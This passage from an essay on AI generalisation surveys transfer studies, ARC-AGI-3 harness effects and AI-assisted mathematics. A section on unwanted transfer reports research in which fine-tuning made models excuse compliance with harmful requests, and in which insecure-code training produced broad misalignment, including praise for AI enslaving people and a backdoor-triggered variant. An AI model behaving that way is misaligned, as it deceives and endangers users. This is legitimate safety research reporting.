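This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for image models. Those lines describe many models on one shift, whereas the partial correlations measure whether models above the line for one shift also tend to be above it for another. To support a claim about transfer, researchers should choose several tests in advance, publish every score and not rely on the average alone.

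### When transfer is unwanted

Training in one domain can also cause unwanted behaviour in another. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics with long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. After training with long reasoning, 67.3% of the model's responses to harmful requests contained excuses such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals.

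In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

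In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Training on insecure code did not have the effect either when the user had asked for that code to teach a computer-security class. Those answers still contained flaws, but they did not deceive the user. The model may therefore have learned something like "act against the user" from the original examples, a rule that applies far beyond code.

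In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It then gave misaligned answers only with the trigger, so a test without it would not have revealed the problem. The effect was also weaker when the researchers trained the model on 500 different examples, repeated, instead of 6,000. Variety in the examples seems to have helped the model generalise beyond code, as it does when the generalisation is useful.

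Broad transfer can do harm, so a developer who trains a model on one subject has to test for harmful changes in unrelated behaviour as well as for useful gains.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He wanted to explain why models do so well on difficult tests but still make basic mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when someone points out the second.

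Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that current models resemble the first, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and create more. He also suspects that developers choose RL tasks with public benchmarks in mind, which would raise test scores more than usefulness.

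Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn abilities such as vision and movement quickly. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning.

Several of the results fit his description. The fine-tuned navigation model had practised one set of directions so thoroughly that it could not use another, and millions of card-game examples made models worse at programming. Countdown is a counterexample, since practising this simple number game improved performance in mathematics, programming and science. But the model needed eight passes through about 20,000 worked examples, and this training may have mainly brought out abilities it already had from pretraining.

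None of these experiments included people, so they can't show that models generalise worse than people do. In the text-based games with hidden rules, Claude Opus 5.5 improved with practice about as much as the top human player, but this was within one game, and Sutskever's argument is about carrying skills from one kind of work to another. Apart from GPT-4o, the models in the transfer experiments were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

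A direct test would give people and models the same practice problems in a newly invented game, then compare their progress in a second new game that shares some of its principles. Control groups would practise something unrelated before starting the second game. People would still have years of experience and models would still have been trained on text from the web, but neither could have practised the games before.

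## Judging success on new puzzles and unsolved research problems

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives people and models the same newly invented games, without explaining them, and counts how many actions each needs. Unsolved problems in research mathematics are another test. Success at either may be weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because a game or problem can be new to everyone and still resemble a model's training data.

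### From ARC-AGI to ARC-AGI-3

The original ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, test whether a solver can infer a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows some pairs of coloured grids, where a rule changes the first grid into the second. The rule might be that every enclosed area turns yellow. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The next puzzle has a different rule, so the solver can't reuse the last answer, though it helps to know what kinds of rules the designers tend to use.

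ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games instead. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model finished half the levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

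The best model at the March 2026 release scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

### Two harnesses

The two set-ups used different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a task. Here, the harness shows the model the grid, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see on its next turn.

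OpenAI had examined the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, so part of its low score came from the harness discarding what it had worked out.

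OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on unpublished games show the same effect. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
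| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The first column is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The second shows what Astra can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Human testers also remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. With reasoning switched off, there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, so the way the adapter handles the game's history probably matters a great deal.

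TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase over Sol's 7.8%.

Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, later claimed an even larger effect from the harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's software, compared with 30.16% without it. This is the vendor's own figure, and it would be weaker evidence of generalisation if it came from the public games rather than the unpublished ones.

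### How much came from training for the format?

Developers can look at the 25 public games and generate thousands of similar ones for training. Each hidden game could then be a new example of a type the model has already trained on. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this training Astra had, or can tell its effect from a broader improvement using the published scores.

The evidence is indirect. Changing the harness raised Sol's score without any training, so format training can't explain that increase. ARC Prize (2026) mentions a contestant who found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score, which suggests that tuning a system to the known games carries over imperfectly. However, that system was built around a much weaker model. Astra also did well in the text-based games of Learn2Play Bench, which have hidden rules but a very different format.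 Training on ARC-style grids alone is therefore unlikely to explain its performance, but OpenAI may have trained the model on many kinds of games.

A better test would compare two versions of Astra, one trained with such games and one without, but only OpenAI could run it. Outsiders could test Astra on a new type of game designed after its release, ideally one with partly random rules, because all the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic.

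### Ten questions with encrypted answers

Mathematicians can test a model on questions whose answers exist but have never been public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers and kept them encrypted for a short time. A model could not have recalled these proofs, although it may have read about every method they use.

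OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of them had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credits the model with solving five of the ten, with some human involvement. Experts reviewed the output and asked the model to expand on some answers, but nobody suggested a proof strategy. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, estimates that all the models together solved about eight. The models also produced thousands of pages of worthless proofs, often with a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

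The organisers did not grade this first round. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a stricter second round, in which four systems were formally graded on ten new problems. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams built around publicly available models.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Announcements of solved problems rarely include the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results by an early version of Astra. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, remarks that OpenAI said each success cost under $2,000, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

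Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmarks, therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom maintains a catalogue of the mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

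Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, including failures. Some successes were also a matter of luck, as Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three.

The 3% probably understates how often Astra can find a proof, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large task in itself. In May, an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep known theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

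No one had solved any of the 68 problems when Epoch chose them, so the answers could not have been in the training data. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. A newer model could evidently solve some of the problems on which Astra had failed within its budget.

### What has held up since October

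OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts by the model on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

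| Test | Problems attempted | Solved | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first round | 10 | About 8 by all models together | Experts, without formal grading |
| OpenAI's August selection | Not disclosed | 10 | Lean |
| Astra on Epoch's fixed budget | 68 | 2 | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 claimed in full | Lean for about 42% of main results |

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his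 field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

A Lean proof settles only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. Four days after the release, Leech and his co-authors noted that nobody had yet confirmed the match for these manuscripts. A case from September shows that the worry is reasonable. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, but Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that its Lean proof does not correspond to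 the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, so the model may have found two different proofs.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later.

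Alpöge had prepared for years and steered the work towards a promising approach, so this was not a test of Claude alone. Claude then made advances beyond his expertise. The Fields medallist James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Until someone does, it is hard to tell how much of it is new and how much is a very long combination of known ideas. Lean can't help with this, because it checks whether each step follows and doesn't measure originality.

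### Hard problems nearby and easy tasks far away

An unsolved problem can be close to the training data. Suppose nobody had worked out the volume of a silo made of a cylinder and half a sphere. The problem would be open, but anyone who knew the formulas for both volumes could solve it by adding the two results. Some open problems in mathematics are like this on a larger scale, and can be solved by combining existing methods from separate fields. Others have had little attention. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems proved easy once someone made a modest effort.

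After Astra proved that a certain kind of group (in the algebraic sense) exists, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved it in ordinary chats. thezvi concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to such a result is often just asking the right question. However, knowing that a solution exists is a hint, because the person asking then knows where to look and which answer to expect.

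Easy tasks can be a long way from the training data. The 15-puzzle transformer solved almost every scrambled board and failed on a board one move from the end. Difficulty for people and distance from the training data are therefore separate questions:

| | Close to the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | A school sum in base 10 | An almost solved board, for the 15-puzzle model |
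| Hard for people | An open problem that known methods can solve | An open problem that needs a new concept |

Nobody can place most open problems in this table in advance, since that would require knowing the solution.

### Is it only recombination?

François Chollet and Yann LeCun are among the best-known critics of the idea that making language models larger is enough to reach human-level intelligence. Chollet has long argued that a language model stores many small procedures from its training data, retrieves and blends them on request, and fails when none of them fits. LeCun argues that learning to predict text is the wrong route, mainly because it does not produce a good enough model of the physical world. In a paper he co-wrote, he also argued that learning in many dimensions is always extrapolation, so his criticism does not depend on models staying inside a convex hull.

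Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

The reply is that human discoveries are much the same. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem relied on decades of other people's work on elliptic curves and modular forms. Finding the right combination can still be extremely hard. Suppose a proof needs three known results in the right order, out of 10,000 candidates. There are

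$$10{,}000^3 = 10^{12}$$

possible sequences, and testing one per second would take over 30,000 years. If a model can narrow the choice to ten candidates at each step, and the right one is always among them, only 1,000 sequences remain. Testing them takes 17 minutes. In this picture, training supplies both the parts and a sense of which ones to try, and a reliable check identifies the sequence that works.

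The two sides can talk past each other, because "recombination" covers several claims of different strength:

| Claim | Prediction | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can only retrieve whole solutions | They fail at unexplained games and open problems | Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, Lean proofs for open Erdős problems |
| Models can combine known parts but cannot invent new ones | They fail when a problem needs a new concept | No clear case yet |
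| Recombination with search and checking is enough for most discoveries | Better guidance, more attempts and better checks bring more solutions | Many repeated attempts by Astra that solved nothing |

The first claim can no longer be defended. ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, had predicted more specifically that AI systems would need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now says there has been meaningful progress towards generalisation, but that Astra is not AGI. The result is also hard to reconcile with Sutskever's view that models generalise much worse than people, although it counts only actions within a game, not Astra's training or its reasoning between moves.

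The second claim is harder to test, but Astra's method on ARC-AGI-3 fits it quite well. When ARC Prize let it write code, Astra built a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements. Each part is a familiar kind of program, although the game was new. In mathematics, Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from earlier in 2026 that used a field nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. One mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credits OpenAI's model with "original ingenious ideas". But applying an existing field to a new problem is also recombination, even when it is ingenious.

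The claim is testable only if its proponents define beforehand what counts as a part. Otherwise a critic can afterwards describe any success as recombination, since every proof consists of known logical steps. One could ask experts to name open problems that they believe require a new concept, then see whether models solve fewer of those than of equally old problems that seem to need only known methods. LeCun's claim needs a different test, because results on grid games and formal proofs are weak evidence of whether a model understands physical objects.

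The third claim has held up well where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, programming and games. Its weakness is that success depends heavily on the guidance about what to try. Epoch recorded 172 attempts by Astra at problems it never solved. Astra tried most of these problems two to five times, so extra attempts alone achieved little there. A newer model solved some of them within two months, which suggests that it was better at choosing what to try. The claim would be in doubt if better models and larger budgets stopped producing new solutions even where every proof could be checked.

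Selected successes don't show how often models succeed. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) therefore tests models on conjectures drawn at random from a collection that mathematicians have published. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) recommends stating claims of success using a template with blanks for the tools, cost, human supervision, kind of task, success rate and quality of the result. For Epoch's main run, the completed claim would be that Astra, working alone for at most $300 per problem, produced valid Lean proofs or disproofs for 3% of 68 difficult Erdős problems.

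### Can agents reach beyond their weights?

An agent is a model in a harness that lets it take actions, such as searching documents or running programs, and use the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that such systems can handle inputs that no practical change to the model's parameters (its weights) could cover. They define the inputs within reach of the parameters as

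$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{for some } \theta' \in \Theta,\ \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)] \leq \varepsilon\}$$

Here Θ is the set of parameter settings that developers could practically reach, L measures the error, and ε is the largest acceptable expected error. According to the paper, two kinds of input lie outside the set of inputs defined above. Some need information that is missing from the training data and can't be worked out from it, such as yesterday's news or a private document, but that a search engine can provide. Others need exact computation that the network can't do but a calculator can, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers.

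An agent can reach everything its parameters cover plus everything its tools make possible, so its range is larger whenever the tools add something. Wang and colleagues call this proposition tautological by design. The substantive question is whether important inputs really are beyond what the parameters can cover, and the answer depends on how one defines Θ, which they deliberately leave loose. The argument is convincing for missing information, because training cannot supply a fact that appears nowhere in the data. It is weaker for arithmetic, since small transformers have learned to add 50-digit numbers when the numbers were suitably formatted.

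They also want an agent to recognise how an input is unfamiliar, choose a suitable response and check the result. For example, an agent should search when asked about a recent event, but may need to adapt the model when given an unfamiliar type of image. Their strict definition requires an agent to be able to choose between updating the model and doing something else, and they accept that many existing techniques meet only some of the conditions.

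Compiler errors helped GPT-5 in Idris, which supports the practical side of the argument. But access to tools doesn't guarantee success, as the weaker models in the rare-language tests showed. All five models in Epoch's run could use Lean, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and a computer algebra system, but four solved nothing. Success also depends on what the model looks up, which program it writes and what it does when the check fails.
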